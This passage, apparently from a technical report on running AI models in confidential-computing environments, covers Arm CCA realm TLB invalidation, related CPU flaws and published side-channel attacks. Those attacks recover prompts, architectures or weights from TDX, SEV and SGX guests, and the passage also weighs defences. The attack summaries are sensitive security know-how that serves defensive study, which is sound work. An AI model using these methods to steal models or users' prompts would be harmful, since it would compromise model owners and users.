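| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1 | Modified software, commands sent in groups | under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 4 | Mostly long replies | about 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 8 | Mostly long replies | about 3% |

The large loss in the first row has two causes, and the modified software in the third row mostly removes both. Confidential mode makes the server wait for each new token to arrive from the GPU before it can prepare the next step. Commands also take longer to send because they go through an encrypted channel. One command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, and a language model needs many commands for each token. In a simulated model with 36 layers and a batch of eight requests, one step needed about 181 commands and took 2.4 times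 as long in confidential mode. Recording the whole step and sending it as one unit reduced that to 1.04 times as long.

Each command is delayed by the same amount however many users the server handles at once. If a step produces one token for each of 64 users, the delay is spread over 64 tokens, so larger batches reduce the overhead per token. They don't reduce the per-token overhead of encryption between GPUs in this way, because a larger batch also sends more data over the links. Using eight GPUs for a model that fits on four therefore adds overhead.

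The GPUs exchange the most data while they process a prompt, so a server that handles long prompts and gives short answers can slow down far more than one that gives long replies. For MiniMax-M2.7, the slowdown fell to about 3.6% at realistic reply lengths and was too small to measure with a context of 32,000 tokens. Training, which involves constant exchanges between GPUs, was 10 to 13% slower on eight GPUs.

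Loading a model takes longer too. Encrypted transfers to one B200 reached about 10 GB per second, so the 140 GB of weights in the example would take 14 seconds. Using more processor threads didn't help, and with 16 threads the speed fell to 5.4 GB per second. Slow loading matters most to a service that often switches between models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study in which swapping models was faster without confidential mode.

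## Can a stale cached translation reopen a closed page?

The page tables and the granule protection table are stored in memory, and reading them for every access would make a processor very slow. Each core therefore keeps recent results in a small cache called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) and reuses them. When firmware changes a table to shut the host out of a granule, a core that still has the old result can keep using it.

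### What a TLB stores

Suppose both stages of translation use four levels of tables. To read one stage 1 entry, the core first has to find the table that contains it, which takes four reads of the stage 2 tables, and then read the entry itself. Four levels make 20 reads, and translating the final address takes 4 more:

4 × (4 + 1) + 4 = 24 reads before the core can fetch a single weight.

A TLB entry replaces all of this with one lookup. It holds the program's address, the physical page that address maps to, the page's permissions, and a tag identifying the virtual machine. Processors with realms can also cache results from the granule protection table, so the check on every access may use a stored result instead of the table itself.

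A core's TLB holds a few thousand entries at most. With 4 KB pages, 2,000 entries cover about 8 MB of the example model's 140 GB. Li and colleagues designed the RMM to also map adjacent memory in larger blocks. With 2 MB blocks, the weights need about 67,000 entries instead of 34 million.

The core doesn't check the tables for changes, so an old entry stays in the TLB until the core reuses its space or software removes it. That can take a long time on a mostly idle core. Arm processors have an invalidation instruction, TLBI, which one core can broadcast to the others. They also have a barrier instruction, DSB, which makes a core wait until its earlier operations have finished.

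### Two cores and one granule

Suppose that core 1 runs host software that has been using granule p as ordinary memory, while core 2 handles the request to move p to the realm world:

1. Core 1 reads p. Its TLB now holds the translation and the result that the normal world may use p.
2. On core 2, the root monitor changes p's entry in the granule protection table from normal to realm.
3. Core 2 runs a barrier, which waits until the other cores can see the change.
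4. Core 2 broadcasts an invalidation for p.
5. Core 2 runs a second barrier. This waits until the other cores have discarded their entries and finished any access that used them.
6. The RMM gives p to the company's realm, and the model server decrypts 2,048 weights into it.
7. The host software on core 1 tries to read p again. Core 1 has no stored result, so it checks the table and raises a fault.

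Without steps 3 to 5, core 1 could still use its result from step 1, and the read would go through. Both barriers are necessary. If the firmware left out the first, core 1 could discard its old entry and then reload it before the change to the table reached core 1. If it left out the second, the server could start writing weights while core 1 was still using the old entry.

Arm's separate encryption for each world limits the damage in this example, because the host should see only scrambled numbers when it reads the weights. A write through the stale translation would still corrupt them.

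An old entry could do more harm between two realms. Suppose the host takes p from a realm of its own and gives it to the company's realm. Because p stays in the realm world throughout, the granule protection check allows both realms to use it. If a core kept the old stage 2 translation and all realms shared one encryption key, the host's realm could read the company's weights in plain form. The separate encryption contexts in TF-RMM 0.8.0 should prevent this on chips that support them.

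### Which invalidations the 2022 proof covers

Li and colleagues proved that a barrier and then an invalidation follow every page table removal, a rule that applies to the root monitor as well as the RMM. They also showed that the firmware never changes an entry directly from one page to another. It makes at most one page table write while it holds a lock, so another core can't read a half-finished change.

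The RMM's own page tables need similar care. The RMM maps a granule only when it needs it and unmaps it afterwards, whereas Linux keeps all memory mapped. This makes it harder for an attacker to exploit a bug. Each core makes these temporary mappings in a range of addresses that no other core uses. The root monitor's page table, by contrast, never changes after start-up. A realm's call to the hypervisor includes four map or unmap operations of about 100 nanoseconds each, which together take up roughly a fifth of the call.

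The proof's condition concerns page tables, but step 2 of the example changes the granule protection table. Li and colleagues don't describe a matching condition for that table or a model of cached results from it. They argue that the host can't reach a delegated granule because the table labels it as realm memory. They mention caching these checks only when discussing speed, and there they expect it to work well.

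The published proof therefore supports the invalidation when a granule leaves a realm, but apparently not the invalidation when a granule leaves the host. The tests couldn't have exposed a missing step, because they ran on an older Arm board with no granule protection table. The later proof by Yang and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because it doesn't cover the released root monitor's changes to that table.

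Even for page tables, the proof shows only that the firmware issues the right instructions. Arm disclosed three flaws in 2026 that can stop a chip from carrying out those instructions properly.

### A core that keeps the old entry

The first flaw involves CPP RCTX, an instruction that software uses to defend against side channels by limiting how far one program's behaviour can influence the data that the processor fetches in advance for another. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-0647 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, running this instruction on certain Arm cores may inhibit a TLB invalidation sent to the same core, whether by that core or another. The core may then keep entries it should have discarded, as core 1 would in the example if step 4 had no effect.

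*CVE-2025-0647* (2026), from Croatia's computer security agency CERT.hr, rates the flaw's severity at 7.9 out of 10, with a high impact on both confidentiality and integrity. The score takes into account that an attacker needs high privileges on the machine, which normally makes a flaw less serious. A hostile cloud operator already has those privileges, so the requirement does little to protect a model's owner.

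Trusted Firmware-A, the project that develops the root monitor, issued workarounds for nine core designs. Three are Neoverse server designs: N2, V2 and V3. The others are Cortex-A710, Cortex-X2, X3, X4 and X925, and C1-Ultra, which are mainly for phones and other consumer devices. The project's *Arm CPU Specific Build Macros* lists the workaround as on by default. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-0647* (2026), another vulnerability listing, shows no vendor fix despite these firmware patches.

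Neither the database entry nor the patch list mentions realms. Microsoft's Cobalt 200, which implements Arm CCA, uses Neoverse V3 cores, so the question matters for at least one server processor in use. If the flaw lets a core keep an old stage 2 translation, a realm could still reach a page it had lost. It is less clear whether the core could also keep old results from the granule protection table, which a host would need to get past the check in step 7. Either way, a model's owner should insist on firmware that includes the workaround.

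### Writes that arrive late

In the second flaw, the core discards its old entry correctly, but a write that used the entry may not have finished. Trusted Firmware-A's *Advisory TFV-17 (CVE-2025-10263)* describes this flaw as involving a write that crosses the boundary between two pages. Another core invalidates the translation for at least one of those pages and runs the barrier. Under complex conditions inside the chip, the barrier may finish before part of the write has reached memory.

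If this happened in the example, core 1 could start a write before p moved to the realm world and finish it after the server had loaded its weights. Because the write crosses a page boundary, the late part would be at the start or end of p. One store instruction writes a few dozen bytes at most, enough to damage a handful of weights. With separate encryption for each world, the host shouldn't be able to choose the values that the realm reads back.

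The flaw does not affect reads, according to *Arm*, a security notice from the Xen hypervisor project. It can't directly give the host a copy of the weights, but a late write could alter a page table instead of a weight. Xen warns that a malicious virtual machine might gain the hypervisor's privileges this way. Trusted Firmware-A reports that somebody has demonstrated page table corruption, though nobody has publicly shown a complete takeover.

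AMD's *ARM® CPU Vulnerability* repeats Arm's description of the flaw, which includes bypassing the granule protection table. AMD sells some chips with Arm cores, and its notice also gives Arm's severity scores of 8.8 and 9.3 out of 10. The higher score applies to systems that let untrusted people run code. The fix is to issue the invalidation and the barrier a second time. If several invalidations share one barrier, software needs to repeat only the last invalidation and the barrier.

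| Flaw | What can happen | Server cores with the flaw | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-0647 | A core keeps an old entry | Neoverse N2, V2, V3 | Firmware workaround, on by default |
| CVE-2025-10263 | Part of a write arrives late | Neoverse N1, N2, V1, V2, V3, V3AE | A second invalidation and barrier, off by default in TF-A |
| CVE-2026-0995 | Accesses by the matrix unit finish late | None; the flaw is in the C1-Pro | A barrier on each C1-Pro core, which needs changes to both firmware and operating system |

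The fix for CVE-2025-10263 is off by default because every core in a machine must use it if even one has the flaw. The chip maker or cloud provider therefore has to turn it on when building the firmware. Other software that changes page tables needs its own fix, and NVD's *CVE-2026-53354* describes the one for Linux.

It is unclear how far the firmware fix protects realms. The Trusted Firmware-A project says its firmware uses the affected sequence only in the library that manages translation tables, where the fix adds the second invalidation. Its advisory doesn't mention the code that changes the granule protection table, although that code also has to invalidate old results. The code may be safe for a reason the advisory doesn't give, or step 4 may still need the fix.

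The RMM's exposure depends on which kind of invalidation it uses, because Xen's notice excludes invalidations that apply only to stage 2 information. Hafnium is a hypervisor for the secure world, and its *Advisory HFV-1 (CVE-2025-10263)* describes the danger as privilege escalation "within the same security state". Hafnium doesn't control the granule protection table, so this assessment doesn't settle the question for realms. None of these notices reports a test on a realm.

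The third flaw is in the C1-Pro's matrix unit, the earlier example of how a chip can depart from the proof's assumptions. Morse and Marinas (2026) explain in *KVM*, a patch for the hypervisor built into Linux, that the flaw breaks the guarantees of protected KVM, which shields virtual machines from the main operating system on ordinary Arm processors. The hypervisor can no longer safely take a page from the host and give it to a protected virtual machine, because the host's matrix accesses may still be in progress.

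Repeating the invalidation doesn't help on the C1-Pro. Each affected core has to run a barrier itself, so the root monitor interrupts all of them and waits for them to respond. The operating system has to request this, and *Advisory TFV-16 (CVE-2026-0995)* warns that updating only the operating system or only the root monitor is not enough. On a machine with realms, the host shouldn't be trusted to make that request, so the RMM or the root monitor would have to start the procedure itself whenever it took a page from the host.

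### Copies held by devices

Like the processor's cores, the SMMU has its own TLB, which stores translations for requests from devices. A page isn't closed until that TLB has also discarded its entries for that page. Some SMMUs respond to the invalidations that processor cores broadcast. Otherwise, software queues invalidation commands and waits for the SMMU to signal that it has finished.

A device can also cache translations itself if it uses Address Translation Services (ATS), an optional part of PCIe. It requests a translation from the SMMU, stores it, and marks later memory requests that use it as already translated. The SMMU normally lets these requests through without translating them again. This saves time for a GPU that reads a lot of memory, but it gives the device control over which physical address it presents.

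To close a page, the SMMU sends the device an invalidation message and waits for the device to confirm it. A faulty or malicious device could confirm the message but keep the old translation. It could also make up a physical address and mark it as translated. Software on the server couldn't detect either from the confirmation alone.

The granule protection check still blocks an ordinary device that the host controls, because the SMMU applies it to requests marked as translated. But the check doesn't separate one realm's devices from another's. Once a realm has accepted a GPU, the GPU's requests can count as coming from the realm world, which also holds the company's weights. If the host started its own realm and attached a malicious device to it, that device could present the address of a granule in the company's realm and pass the check.

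Arm's SMMU specification has an optional defence, the Device Permission Table, which records the physical pages a device may reach. The SMMU can check this table before letting through a request marked as translated. The firmware then has to keep another table up to date and clear cached results from it when a page changes owner. The firmware can also turn ATS off for a device, which slows the device but removes the need to trust its cache.

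### Earlier attacks on AMD processors

On Arm, the RMM issues the invalidations for a realm's stage 2 tables, so the host can't skip them. The first two versions of AMD's technology, SEV and SEV-ES, left invalidations to the hypervisor. In *TLB Poisoning Attacks on AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2021), Mengyuan Li and colleagues showed what a hostile hypervisor could do by skipping them.

A virtual machine usually has several virtual processors, and in SEV they all use the same tag in the TLB. Two of them may take turns on one physical core while running different programs. If the hypervisor doesn't clear the TLB between turns, the second program can use translations that the first one left behind. When the second program uses one of its own addresses, it may then read the first program's data or run the first program's code.

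The researchers used this to get past the password check of a remote login server inside a protected virtual machine. In a second version of the attack, an ordinary program inside the virtual machine cooperated with the hypervisor to interfere with another program. In AMD's current technology, SEV-SNP, the processor itself tracks when it has to clear the TLB, so a hypervisor can't simply skip the step.

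SEV-SNP had a different problem with cached data. *CacheWarp*, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2023, concerns the caches that hold memory contents, not the TLB. When a program changes a number, the new value may stay in a cache for some time before the processor writes it to memory. AMD processors have an instruction, INVD, that empties the caches without saving such changes, and a hostile hypervisor could use it to make a confidential virtual machine lose recent writes.

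The virtual machine would then read the older value from memory. That value was correctly encrypted and in the right page, so neither the encryption nor the reverse map table revealed a problem. The attack broke freshness without touching the memory modules. A cache line on these processors is 64 bytes, so losing one could undo the loading of 32 weights.

The researchers' attacks on programs were much more dangerous than damaged weights. They interrupted the virtual machine at chosen moments and discarded particular writes, which let them undo a change to a variable or send a program back to an earlier return address. They logged in through OpenSSH without the password, gained administrator rights through sudo, and recovered a secret key from an encryption library.

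AMD released a microcode update for its third-generation EPYC processors, the first with SEV-SNP, and said that the fourth generation did not have the flaw. It offered no fix for SEV or SEV-ES on the first two generations because it had not designed them to protect memory integrity.

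## What can the host infer without reading memory?

The proofs about realms compare the data that each read returns on a real machine and on an ideal one. Suppose a realm reads a weight twice. The first read takes 300 processor cycles and the second only 50, because the weight is now in a cache. Both reads return the same number, so the two machines still match and the theorem holds. But a host that can detect the difference in timing learns that the realm used that part of memory recently. The proofs can't rule this out because the ideal machine has no clock.

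Most side channels reveal where and when a program uses memory, not what the memory contains, but a host can sometimes infer the contents from this. For example, if a program looks up words in a table, a host that can see which entries it uses knows the words.

Chip makers mostly leave this problem to their customers. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) notes that Intel excludes such side channels from the attacks TDX is meant to stop. AMD's response to the paper is also titled *TDXRay* and describes the techniques as already known and outside what SEV-SNP covers.

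### How the host can watch a virtual machine

A host can learn which pages a virtual machine uses by blocking them. On TDX, the host can have Intel's module block a range of private pages, which it has to do before some kinds of memory management. The virtual machine stops when it touches a blocked page, and the host receives the page's address. The host then unblocks that page, lets the machine continue, and waits for the next fault. Hornetz and colleagues used this method to record the order in which a virtual machine used its pages, even though Intel had taken the page tables out of the hypervisor's control.

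Caches give finer detail. Cores on the same chip share a large cache, which stores recently used memory in lines of 64 bytes. An attacker can fill part of it with their own data, wait, and measure how long the data takes to read back. A slow read means someone else's data has displaced it. Hornetz and colleagues found a more direct method on TDX. If the host tries to read a private address, the processor returns only zeros, but the time it takes depends on whether the virtual machine's data is in the cache. *Memory Under Siege* (Hassan, Roy and Rahaeimehr, 2025) explains that TLBs can leak in a similar way, because an address takes longer to translate when its entry is missing.

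The host can also slow a virtual machine down until it executes one instruction at a time. It controls the timer that interrupts the machine, so it can make the timer fire again almost as soon as the machine resumes. The host can then check the caches and page faults after every instruction. Unlike the false interrupts described earlier, this doesn't change what the program does. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) credits SEV-Step with single-stepping on AMD's SEV-SNP and TDXdown with doing so on Intel's TDX. Intel stopped all the known methods in version 1.5.06 of its TDX module. *TDXploit* then exploited a flaw in the new defence to single-step with over 99.99% accuracy, which is better than attackers had managed without the defence.

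Speculative execution is potentially more serious because it can reveal the contents of memory. A processor guesses what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in the cache. In a Spectre attack, the attacker manipulates these guesses so that the fetched address depends on a secret. Hassan and colleagues list Intel, AMD and Arm processors as affected. Arm's CPP RCTX instruction, described earlier, is one defence. The experiments on AI models described below used other channels.

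Performance counters, which record events such as cache misses, let the host monitor a program's behaviour as it runs. According to *Lost in the Pages*, Gast and colleagues found 228 counters that a hypervisor could still read on SEV-SNP. *Telescope* (2026) presents an attack on TDX that uses performance counters. Power meters built into the processor can also leak information. AMD acknowledges that researchers used them to extract secrets from SEV-ES and SEV-SNP, and notes that a setting in SEV-SNP can stop the hypervisor from reading them.

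| Channel | Finest detail | What it could reveal about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Page faults | 4 KB, or 2,048 weights | Which table entries, neurons or layers the server uses |
| Translation lookaside buffer | One page, usually 4 KB | The same, with more noise |
| Shared cache | 64 bytes, or 32 weights | Individual entries in a small table |
| Single-stepping | One instruction | The sequence of operations, and so the kinds of layer |
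| Speculative execution | Individual bytes | Possibly the weights or the prompt themselves |
| Counters and power | Totals over an interval | The type and amount of work |

### Recovering the architecture

A model's architecture is the number, type and size of its layers. It is worth less than the weights, but some companies keep it secret, and knowing it makes other attacks easier. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) recovered architectures from programs inside Intel's older SGX.

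Park and colleagues single-stepped the program and recorded how long each instruction took. One timing is little help in identifying an instruction, since many take about the same time. But each type of layer calls its own functions, which produce recognisable sequences of timings. The researchers first worked out which function was running and then which part of it, averaging several runs to reduce noise. Overall accuracy was 97.3% for models built with the Darknet library, 96.4% for TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% for ONNX Runtime. For Darknet, they recovered the number and types of layers and several settings with 99.2% accuracy, and the finer settings with 90.9%.

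The attacker needs to know which version of the library the server uses, have a copy of the program and be able to run the model repeatedly. The first two are realistic for open-source software. But on a server like the example, most of the model runs on a GPU, where this kind of stepping doesn't work. Gu and colleagues found that they could see the lengths and timings of GPU commands on an H100. These might give similar clues, but they did not try to recover an architecture from them.

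### Recovering the prompt

Prompts are more exposed, because software usually handles the text on the CPU even when the model runs on a GPU. Before the model can use a prompt, a tokeniser splits it into tokens by looking up pieces of text in a table, and the text determines which entries it reads.

Hornetz and colleagues combined page faults with cache measurements to follow these lookups inside an unmodified TDX virtual machine. From a single trace, they reconstructed prompts that were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2's tokeniser and 94.2% similar for Gemma 3's. The attacker first locates the table in memory by sending their own prompts. As *OTRO* (2026) notes, the table stays in place until the program restarts, so the attacker can use its location to read every later user's prompts. The test machines had fixed clock speeds and one virtual processor per guest, which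 made the measurements less noisy than they would be on a busy cloud server.

The model's first step is another table lookup. Each token in the vocabulary has a row of numbers called an embedding. In the example model, a row contains 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes each:

8,192 × 2 bytes = 16 KB, or four granules per token.

If the embedding table is in the processor's memory, the host could identify the token from page faults alone. *I Know What You Said* (2025) and *Spill The Beans* (2025) describe attacks that recover tokens through processor caches, and the first attack relies partly on embedding lookups. Keeping the table on the GPU avoids this leak, but the server still has to turn the model's reply into text, and *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) shows that cache traces of that step can reveal the reply.

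Some servers also skip calculations to save time. A neuron is a unit in a layer that combines several inputs into one output. In some models most neurons output zero for any given token, so the server needn't load the weights that would multiply those zeros. Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, used this to recover both prompts and replies from a TDX virtual machine:

1. The host watches the virtual machine's disk requests to see when it loads the relevant weights, and then watches newly used pages to find where they went.
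2. During inference, it blocks some of those pages. A fault shows that the corresponding neuron is active.
3. The attacker runs a copy of the same model and tries likely tokens in order until one activates the same neurons. They then move on to the next token.

Watching 100 neurons in the first layer was enough to recover text that scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of matching word sequences on which identical texts score 1. Singling out one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 independent yes-or-no answers, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072. Each neuron gives less information than one such answer because many seldom fire and some fire together, but 100 well-chosen neurons leave few ambiguities. Inference slowed by 3.7% to 7.2%, which a customer might not notice.

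The attacker in SparSEEty already has the base model's weights. That is realistic when a company runs an openly available model, even with private adjustments. For a model with such adjustments, Jo and colleagues needed 400 neurons. A fully secret model would be harder to attack. The experiment also ran the model on a CPU, so it doesn't show the same leak on a confidential GPU.

Many large models have a related feature called a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only a few of the model's many blocks of weights, or experts. If a server keeps the experts in processor memory and loads them when needed, the host could probably see which ones each token uses. A single selection of experts reveals less about a token than 100 neurons do, but the model selects experts again at almost every layer.

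### Reading the traffic instead of the memory

The host carries all the encrypted traffic between users and the server. Encryption hides the text of a reply but usually not its length, and a chatbot that sends each token as soon as it is ready also reveals each token's timing. CyberInsider reports that Microsoft researchers Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or developed an attack called Whisper Leak, which uses packet sizes and timings to identify the topics of conversations. They collected over 21,000 queries for each of 28 language models and trained classifiers to pick out sensitive topics. The attack does not recover the text of a conversation. It needs no control over the server, so an internet provider could use it too, and running the model in a realm would not change the packets.

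Another leak comes from sharing the KV cache between users. If two prompts begin with the same text, the server can save time by reusing the stored keys and values. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) shows that an ordinary user can detect this because the reply starts sooner. The attacker can then guess someone else's prompt one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000, guessing ten tokens all at once could take 10⁵⁰ attempts, while guessing them in order takes at most a million. A host could do this by signing up as a customer. The server's owner can prevent it by not sharing caches between users, though the server then has to repeat some work.

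Forough and colleagues list leaks from token-by-token inference among the open problems for confidential AI.

### Recovering the weights

Weights are harder to steal through these channels. In an ordinary layer, the server multiplies every input by every weight in a fixed order, so the memory addresses it accesses and the number of steps are the same whatever the weights are. To learn the weights, an attacker needs an effect that depends on their values.

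On AMD's processors, encrypted memory provided one. AMD explains that the processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, and that the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, a compromise that avoids storing extra data for every block. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, write the encryption as:

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m, where m = T(a).

Here v is the data, a is its address, T turns the address into a mask m, P is the encryption function, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. If v and a are unchanged, the ciphertext c is unchanged. A host that can read the ciphertext can therefore tell when a program has written the same value to an address twice, without knowing what the value is.

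Values often repeat in a neural network because many of its functions turn a wide range of inputs into the same output. One common function turns every negative number into zero. Which outputs are zero depends on the input and the weights, so the pattern of repeated values contains some information about the weights.

Yuan and colleagues trained a network to take a record of repeated values and produce weights for a substitute model that does the same job as the victim's. They didn't try to recover the exact weights, because a few mistakes can make a model useless. The network learned from models that the researchers had trained themselves for other tasks. The attacker doesn't need to query the victim's model or know its architecture.

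| Model attacked | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, two handwritten digits | 94–98% | 91–97% |
| ResNet, two kinds of chest X-ray | 90–95% | 86–89% |
| ResNet, ten kinds of photograph | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| The same, with 21 copies voting | 90–95% | 91–94% |

The paper's headline range of 77% to 97% excludes the third row's result, which came from a copy with few layers. A deeper copy scored 76% to 83%. The results are still striking for an attack that only watches encrypted memory, but the conditions favoured the attacker. For the transformers, the attention layers were secret and the rest of the model was public. For the smaller models, the researchers simulated the instruction-by-instruction traces because SEV-Step didn't work with the current firmware.

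Choosing among ten kinds of photograph is also far easier than writing text. The study gives no evidence that the method could reproduce a language model with 70 billion weights. When such a model runs on a GPU, most intermediate values never reach the processor's encrypted memory. The prompt may be at greater risk, because *Cipher Steal* (2025), which grew out of *HyperTheft*, recovers a model's inputs from the same kind of pattern.

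The best result here for exact weights comes from *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025), which used memory access patterns in a model's activation functions inside Intel SGX to recover the first layer's weights and biases with an error under 1%. The attack needed 20 queries per input for each weight. Even if it worked on every layer of the example model, 20 queries per weight would total 1.4 trillion queries. Power measurements don't seem to offer an easy alternative, as *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that extracting weights from them is harder than people think.

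### What ciphertext hiding changed

AMD has since added ciphertext hiding, which stops the host from reading a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory. The host instead sees the same fixed value everywhere, so it can no longer tell when a block has changed. AMD's *SNPeek*, a response to another side-channel study, lists this as a Zen 5 feature, along with a change that restricts what the host learns from performance counters. The Linux kernel added support for ciphertext hiding in version 6.18.

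This blocks the software route that HyperTheft relies on, but only where it is available and switched on. AMD introduced SEV-SNP two processor generations before Zen 5, and many of those older servers are still in use. On Linux the feature is optional, and the host must enable it. The kernel's description also covers only reads by the processor. Yuan and colleagues warn that an attacker might still get the ciphertext through a device or by tapping the memory.

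### What the model's answers give away

Even a realm with no side channels has to return answers, and these can reveal something about the data used to train the model. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in the training data. This can work because models tend to be more accurate and confident on examples they were trained on.

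Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, measured how much a realm helps. They considered a company that puts its model on a customer's phone or other device, where the customer is the likely attacker. Outside a realm, the attacker could examine the whole model. Inside one, they saw only the label it chose for each picture. The researchers tested two models on three sets of pictures, with three different amounts of data for the attacker. Averaging their results gives:

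| Model | Attack success with full access | Attack success with the realm's answers only |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 76.6% | 64.1% |
| ResNet18 | 81.3% | 76.5% |

Guessing would succeed about half the time, so the answers alone still revealed a good deal, especially for ResNet18. Abdollahi and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.3 percentage points. The individual results average 8.6, and the reported figure is lower because their total for ResNet18 omits one of its nine comparisons. The attacker did better against the realm in three of the 18 comparisons, so the measure is fairly noisy. They did not run the attack on language models.

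They also estimated that running a model in a realm took 17% to 22% more instructions than in an ordinary virtual machine, across eight models ranging from a 9 MB image classifier to a chatbot with 1.1 billion weights. Much of the extra work came from handling interrupts, which pass through the RMM before they reach the hypervisor. *GUARANTEE* (Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, reported 1.7 times as many instructions for one image model. Both studies counted instructions on Arm's simulator, so neither gives the speed on a real chip, and both excluded side channels.

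### Which defences work

The usual advice is to write constant-time code, in which neither the sequence of instructions nor the memory addresses accessed depend on secret data. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) recommends this inside the virtual machine, and AMD gives similar advice. Ordinary matrix multiplication already comes close, but tokenisers and embedding tables don't, because the address of each lookup depends on the data.

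A program can hide a lookup by reading the whole table every time. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the example model's embedding table takes up about 2.1 GB, so the server would read all of it to get one 16 KB entry. Oblivious memory is more efficient. It moves the entries around and adds dummy reads so that the access pattern no longer depends on the text. *OTRO* applies this to tokenisers. Hornetz and colleagues also built a tokeniser with no data-dependent accesses and found the loss of speed acceptable, which makes sense because tokenising is a tiny part of the work.

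Protecting the model itself in this way would take much more computation. Sparse models and mixtures of experts are fast because they don't use most of their weights for each token. A model that normally uses 8 of its 256 experts per token would do 32 times as much expert computation if it had to use them all. An owner who wants to hide which weights are used has to give up that speed or keep those weights on the GPU, where the host can't track access to them through page faults.

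Constant-time code also doesn't prevent the ciphertext leak. *Cipherfix* addresses this by modifying existing programs to protect the memory writes that handle secrets. In a model server, that would mean protecting nearly every write. Yuan and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the intermediate numbers, since neural networks tolerate small changes, but they didn't test this.

Padding every packet to the same size hides token lengths, and sending several tokens at once hides some of the timing. Both slow the service a little or use more bandwidth. Processing many users' requests in one batch should also obscure the neuron or expert patterns, because the host sees the batch's combined accesses. Batching doesn't hide the tokeniser's lookups if the server tokenises each prompt separately.

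Giving a customer dedicated cores keeps other tenants away from those cores' private caches and TLBs, and flushing the caches between customers removes the traces each one leaves. Neither measure does much against a hostile host. The host decides what runs on each core, can usually still observe the cache that all the cores share, and can see page faults without using any cache. Some fixes have to come from the chip maker. Hornetz and colleagues propose that Intel include the encryption key's identifier in the labels of cache lines, so that a host's failed read would no longer conflict with the virtual machine's data and reveal its presence in the cache.

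### How much of this applies to a realm

The memory and stepping attacks above ran on Intel or AMD processors or on ordinary computers, so we can only infer whether they apply to realms. The network attacks apply directly, because a realm's traffic also passes through the host.

Page faults should be less useful to a host running current versions of Arm's RMM. A host on TDX can block a page and later restore access with its contents intact. On Arm, the RMM wipes any private page that the host reclaims, and the realm has to agree before another page takes its place. A host that tried to trace the model server this way would soon crash it. The host could still learn the order in which the realm first uses its pages if it supplies memory only as the realm needs it.

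Caches are a more likely problem because Arm server cores also share them, and the host can use the basic method of filling a cache and timing the result without reading private memory. The faster method that Hornetz and colleagues found on TDX may not work on Arm, because the granule protection check makes the host's read fail instead of returning zeros. Single-stepping is possible in principle, since the host controls a timer whose interrupts stop the realm, but whether the host can stop it after exactly one instruction depends on the chip.

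The ciphertext attack should fail on a realm if the attacker has only software access, because the granule protection check blocks the host before it sees any ciphertext. Yuan and colleagues count Arm CCA among the designs that reduce this leak, but also among those whose encryption gives repeated results. Someone who could watch the memory modules directly would therefore see the repetition.

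## What if the firmware below the proof is wrong or hostile?

The proofs about realms assume the machine has already booted correctly. Neither proof covers the several other programs that a server runs before that point. If one of those programs loads an altered RMM or sets up the hardware wrongly, the host may be able to read the weights even though the verified code has no bugs.

### From power-on to the first realm

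Arm describes a chain of programs in which each one checks the next before running it. It leaves many details to the chip maker, but on a server with the separate security processor that Arm recommends, the order is roughly this:

1. The security processor starts from code that nobody can change after manufacture.
2. Smaller controllers start their own firmware. One of them manages power and may also set up the memory modules.
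3. The main processor starts from its boot ROM. Early loaders find the root monitor in storage, check it and copy it into memory on the chip.
4. The root monitor reserves some external memory for the granule protection table and fills the table in.
5. Firmware in the root world checks the RMM and loads it into encrypted memory.
6. The host's own firmware starts, followed by its hypervisor and operating system.

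Each piece of trusted firmware comes with a signed description that gives its version, its signer and its expected hash. The program that loads it computes the actual hash and stops if the two differ. It also sends the result to the security processor, which adds it to a running record:

new record = H(old record, hash of the firmware)

Here H is a hash function. Software can add to the record but can't set it to a chosen value, and only a full reset clears it. An attacker who takes over the root monitor after start-up therefore can't hide which version was loaded. But the takeover leaves no trace in the record, so a customer would still see approved firmware.

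| Part of the chain | Do the 2022 and 2026 proofs cover it? |
|---|---|
| Security processor and other controllers | No |
| Boot ROM and early loaders (BL1 and BL2 in TF-A) | No |
| Root monitor, start-up code | No |
| Root monitor, the part that keeps running (BL31 in TF-A) | Yes for the 2022 prototype; for the released version, only the secrecy of a realm's registers |
| RMM | Mostly, for the 2022 prototype and version 0.3.0 |
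| The host's firmware and software | No, but a realm doesn't have to trust them |

*Realm Management Monitor*, the RMM's manual, describes a fault in the root-world code below the RMM as usually a critical vulnerability that the RMM can't easily counter. The manual leaves such faults out of its threat model.

### Flaws in the parts outside the proofs

*Security Handling* lists 17 security advisories for TF-A. Judging by their titles, seven concern processor flaws, such as the late writes described earlier, and five concern loading or updating firmware.

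*Advisory TFV-15 (CVE-2026-34878)* (2026) describes a flaw in the early loaders. TF-A can pack its firmware into one file, with a table of contents that lists each image's position and length. The table is unsigned, and the loaders use it before they have authenticated anything. They didn't check the positions and lengths properly, although Arm's security model requires a loader to verify sizes before copying. A host that could alter the file could make a loader read past the end and copy secure memory to a place the host can read.

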